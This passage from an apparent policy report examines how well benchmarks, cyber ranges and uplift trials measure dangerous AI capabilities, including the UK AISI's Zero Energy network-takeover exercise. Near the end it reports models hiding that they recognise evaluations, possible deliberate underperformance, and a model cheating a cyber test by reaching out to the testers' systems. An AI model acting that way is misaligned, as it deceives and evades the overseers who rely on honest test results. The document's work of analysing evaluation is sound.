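|---|---|---|
| General leaderboard | The model knows a lot or reasons well | Whether it can do anything dangerous |
| Domain benchmark | It knows a dangerous subject or has one of the skills | Whether it can combine those skills in an attack |
| Realistic exercise | It can do the whole task under test conditions | Whether it would succeed against people trying to stop it |

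*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the tasks in capability tests as proxies for the capability that matters. One difficulty it mentions is that developers' capability thresholds can be fairly abstract. A threshold such as "meaningful help for novices" doesn't specify which questions a tester should ask or what score is too high.

### What a leaderboard rank depends on

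A model can score well from memory if a benchmark's questions were in its training data. Researchers call this contamination, and public tests are the most exposed to it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a fixed snapshot of a public test of chemical knowledge, which makes scores comparable between models, but anyone collecting training data can collect the questions too. To reduce this risk, OpenAI supplemented ExploitBench with newer flaws. The classified US test avoids the problem, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside validation.

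Developers can also choose which results to submit. Suppose a company has ten equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each score by about 10 points (one standard deviation). If the company publishes only the best score, it gains about 15 points on average without improving the model. A company that wanted to stay out of a strict tier could publish the worst score or keep the model off the leaderboard.

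The choice of benchmark can matter even more. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared how three safety benchmarks for AI agents ranked the same 18 models. The median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, so a model near the top of one list could be near the bottom of another. Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks measure different behaviours, such as resisting hidden instructions and refusing harmful tasks. General leaderboards may agree more closely, but any disagreement matters for China's draft top-ten condition, which doesn't specify a leaderboard.

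### Whether general ability predicts dangerous ability

If general scores predicted dangerous abilities well, regulators could skip the harder tests. The evidence is mixed, and much of it is indirect.

One benchmark in *Safety, or Just Capability?* measures how well a model recognises unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents' actions, which is a different skill from causing harm. Across 20 models, accuracy on this task had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 0.49 with GPQA, a harder science test. But the share of harmless records that a model correctly identified as harmless had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU, down from 0.85 among the first nine models. Regulators should be wary of correlations from so few models, because they will rarely have more than a handful of frontier models to compare.

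*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores. This is partly a result of how the paper calculates the score, which is the average of two refusal rates and two measures of how little the model knows about hazardous biology. Take an invented model that refuses every harmful request but gets 80 and 60 per cent on the two knowledge tests:

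(0.2 + 0.4 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.65

A less knowledgeable model that gets 40 and 50 per cent and refuses only nine requests in ten scores higher:

(0.6 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 ≈ 0.73

A regulator who wants to know how much damage a model could do without its safeguards should look at the knowledge scores separately.

*FUSE* (2026) tests models on 3,773 chemistry and biology questions, 138 of which it classes as enabling. Models did worse on the enabling questions than on the whole set, by up to 16.8 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku and 14.8 for Kimi K3. *FUSE* concludes that general scientific proficiency overstates what a model knows about carrying out hazardous work. This matters most for rules that use a fixed cutoff score, because if every model dropped by 15 points, the general score would still rank them correctly.

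The link with general ability seems stronger for hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of better programming and autonomy. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this view, since it kept most of its hacking ability after Moonshot filtered its training data. But it did lose some, and a general programming score might not have shown that loss.

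### Benchmarks for one dangerous subject

WMDP is a common benchmark for hazardous knowledge, with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) uses it because the questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse to answer. This lets testers measure a model's knowledge separately from its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

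Tests of knowledge do not directly measure a model's ability to cause harm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that a higher score on its chemical test does not by itself show that a model could help make a weapon. Newer benchmarks use tasks closer to real work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests the biological skills of AI agents that can use tools, and relies more on automatic checks of the files they produce than on human grading. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that use raw laboratory data, because benchmarks built from the tidy charts in published papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary lab work.

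Cyber benchmarks can test skills more directly, but each tests only some of them. ExploitBench, which testers also used for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), supplies the flaw, so the model doesn't have to find one. After its perfect score there, GPT-6 Astra did less well on harder tests reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
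|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (attacks with many steps) | 27% | 59% |

FrontierCyber's challenges use real software and hardware. Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels don't match how hard the challenges were for this model. A regulatory threshold of "solves most medium challenges" would have excluded Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical.

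Scores on different cyber benchmarks can't simply be combined. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review, points out that the benchmarks differ in their tasks, the software around the model and what counts as success. It adds that the benchmarks do not estimate the risk of real attacks.

Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can't distinguish them. A model twice as good as Astra would also get 100 per cent on ExploitBench. This does little harm to a rule with a single pass mark, since both models should be in the strict class. It matters more for a ranking, or for a policy like OpenAI's that has a second, higher level.

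### The UK's Zero Energy exercise

AISI builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview on a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level hacking puzzles that test one skill at a time. It was also the first model to finish the range, but did so in only three of ten attempts.

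The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a much harder one. Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI did not plant a way in for models to find. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

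*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system for controlling accounts. The network's defences include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection software. Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details. Its goal was to take control of the research section by recovering an encoded copy of the administrator's password. It was given only that goal and had no internet access or human help. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

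| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate below 78 per cent in these conditions would do this well less than one time in twenty.

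Both Astra models did original research to get in. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this in its earlier ranges. It thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

AISI accidentally made the task easier by misconfiguring a router, which let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares this to an attacker who already has a foothold. The exercise is therefore good evidence that the models can move through a hardened network and take it over, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

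The network was also unusual in some ways. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network had no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways to break in but also less to search through.

The test's most important limit is that no security team watched for intruders or responded to alerts, although protection software ran automatically. In a typical successful run, GPT-6.2 Astra spent 15 hours experimenting on the company's systems, and a competent team might have noticed and disconnected it. The result therefore can't show whether the model could avoid detection, stay in the network afterwards or do lasting damage. It is better evidence of the risk to an organisation with nobody on watch overnight than of the risk to a large bank.

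### Trials of AI help in biology

A language model can attack a computer network by itself, but a person has to do the laboratory work to make a pathogen. Researchers therefore measure uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than without it.

The best recent controlled study is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It compared 77 novices who could use AI models with 76 who could use only the internet. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on the main steps for producing a virus from genetic material. The researchers had decided in advance to count how many people completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did, compared with five in the internet group.

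With so few successes, this is not strong evidence that AI made no difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. By a standard formula, a trial would need around 300 people in each group to detect a doubling reliably. AI may have helped with one task, growing cells. Among the participants who stayed for the whole study, 80 per cent of the AI group succeeded at it, compared with 63 per cent of the internet group.

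One explanation for the disappointing result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that comes only from experience. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analyses the participants' conversations with the models and offers another explanation, which is that the models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so if bad advice was a large part of the problem, the same trial with current models might have a different result. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also argues that people rely too much on inexperience to prevent misuse, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

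AI helps novices with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. On a test of practical virology, the average score rose from 5.1 to 27.7 per cent.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects these and earlier studies, including the following:

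| Study | Participants | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercise, 2024 | 15 teams | AI and internet, or internet alone | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Controlled trial with three groups | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory | AI group did better, but too few people to be sure |
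| Computer-based study, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer | Large uplift |
| Laboratory trial, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | No significant uplift on the main measure |

The studies used different models, people and tasks, so they don't establish that AI helps on a computer but not in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing their uplift estimates directly. It also notes that the effect depends on who gets the help. A lone novice still has to do the experiments, whereas an organised group can pool its skills and equipment. Even a small improvement to a well-equipped state programme could be serious. The novice trials therefore provide little evidence about whether a model meets Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons, which concerns well-funded teams.

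The choice of comparison also matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls the model's contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial" compared with open-weight models. That may be a fair reason to release this model, but the baseline changes as new open-weight models come out. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem by tying their baselines to fixed dates.

### Why a low score may be wrong

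A model that fails a test may still be dangerous if the testers didn't bring out its full ability. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but AISI acknowledges that it might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts. AISI also calls the Astra results a lower bound, since better tools or a human guide could improve them. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model in isolation understates the risk, because attackers combine it with tools and other software.

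Testers can also miss an ability that works only occasionally. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into a network on each run, and testers run it 12 times. The chance that every run fails is 0.95^12, or 54 per cent, so the testers would probably report no success. An attacker who ran it 60 times would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. At $168 each, the 60 runs would cost about $10,000.

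Later changes to a model or its tools can make an accurate test result out of date. A company might connect the model to better tools after the test, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. A regulator could repeat the test whenever the developer releases a new version, but wouldn't know about most changes that other people make.

Models also increasingly recognise that they are being tested, and they don't always disclose it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of cases. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

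Recognising a test is a problem only if it changes what the model does. In Anthropic's audits, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of transcripts. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little idea of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Those audits tested how the model chose to behave, and such tests are easier to distort than tests of ability. A model that knows it is in a hacking test may still do its best. But if it deliberately did badly, testers might not find out, as OpenAI discovered when it instructed Astra to underperform.

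A high score can also overstate a model's ability, because models sometimes cheat. AISI reported that in one cyber test, which it had accidentally made impossible, a model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. A tester who looked only at the score might mistake successful cheating for a successful attack. Such cheating may itself be a sign of danger, but it isn't the ability the test was meant to measure.

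### Testing only after training

Developers can estimate compute before training, but they can't test a model until it is at least partly trained. Testing may also need strong precautions, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

Developers can reduce the delay by testing unfinished versions at intervals during training. This should catch an ability that grows gradually, but success on a long task can rise suddenly. If a model has to complete 32 steps and has a 90 per cent chance of completing each one, independently of the others, it finishes the whole task only 3 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it finishes 72 per cent of the time. Testers will get an earlier warning if they record how many steps a model completes as well as whether it finishes.

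Forecasts could help as well, but recent ones have been too low. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded the projections. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of tasks that models can complete would have roughly doubled during the five months it took to build the Zero Energy range, which AISI had expected to stay difficult for much longer.

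Good tests are also slow. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. AISI may have shared its findings with OpenAI before the release, but the public couldn't use them to judge whether OpenAI should go ahead. The laboratory trial in biology took even longer, and developers had replaced the models used in it by the time the results came out.

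### Where tests give direct evidence

Despite these problems, a test result can be direct evidence of a dangerous ability, which training compute never is. If a model takes over a hardened network in 12 out of 12 attempts, it has shown that ability whether its training took 10^24 operations or 10^27. Most weaknesses of testing affect low scores. Poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance can hide an ability, but they can't produce a working attack on a previously unsolved network.

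This argument is strongest for cyber capabilities, because testers can watch a model carry out a whole attack, though they still have to be careful about what they conclude from a success. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the National Cyber Security Centre, cautions that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model will find and fix real vulnerabilities. Officials ran weekly sessions in which teams used AI to search the government's own public code for flaws, which is closer to actual use than any benchmark. Tests against a live security team would fill the largest gap that Zero Energy left.

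Only the developers have comparably direct evidence about automated AI research. Chemical weapons tests such as the one in the Beam report measure knowledge, not the ability to make anything.

Biology is in between, because researchers can safely test knowledge, planning and individual laboratory skills, but not the whole task. The best trial of those laboratory skills so far used models that are now more than a year old.
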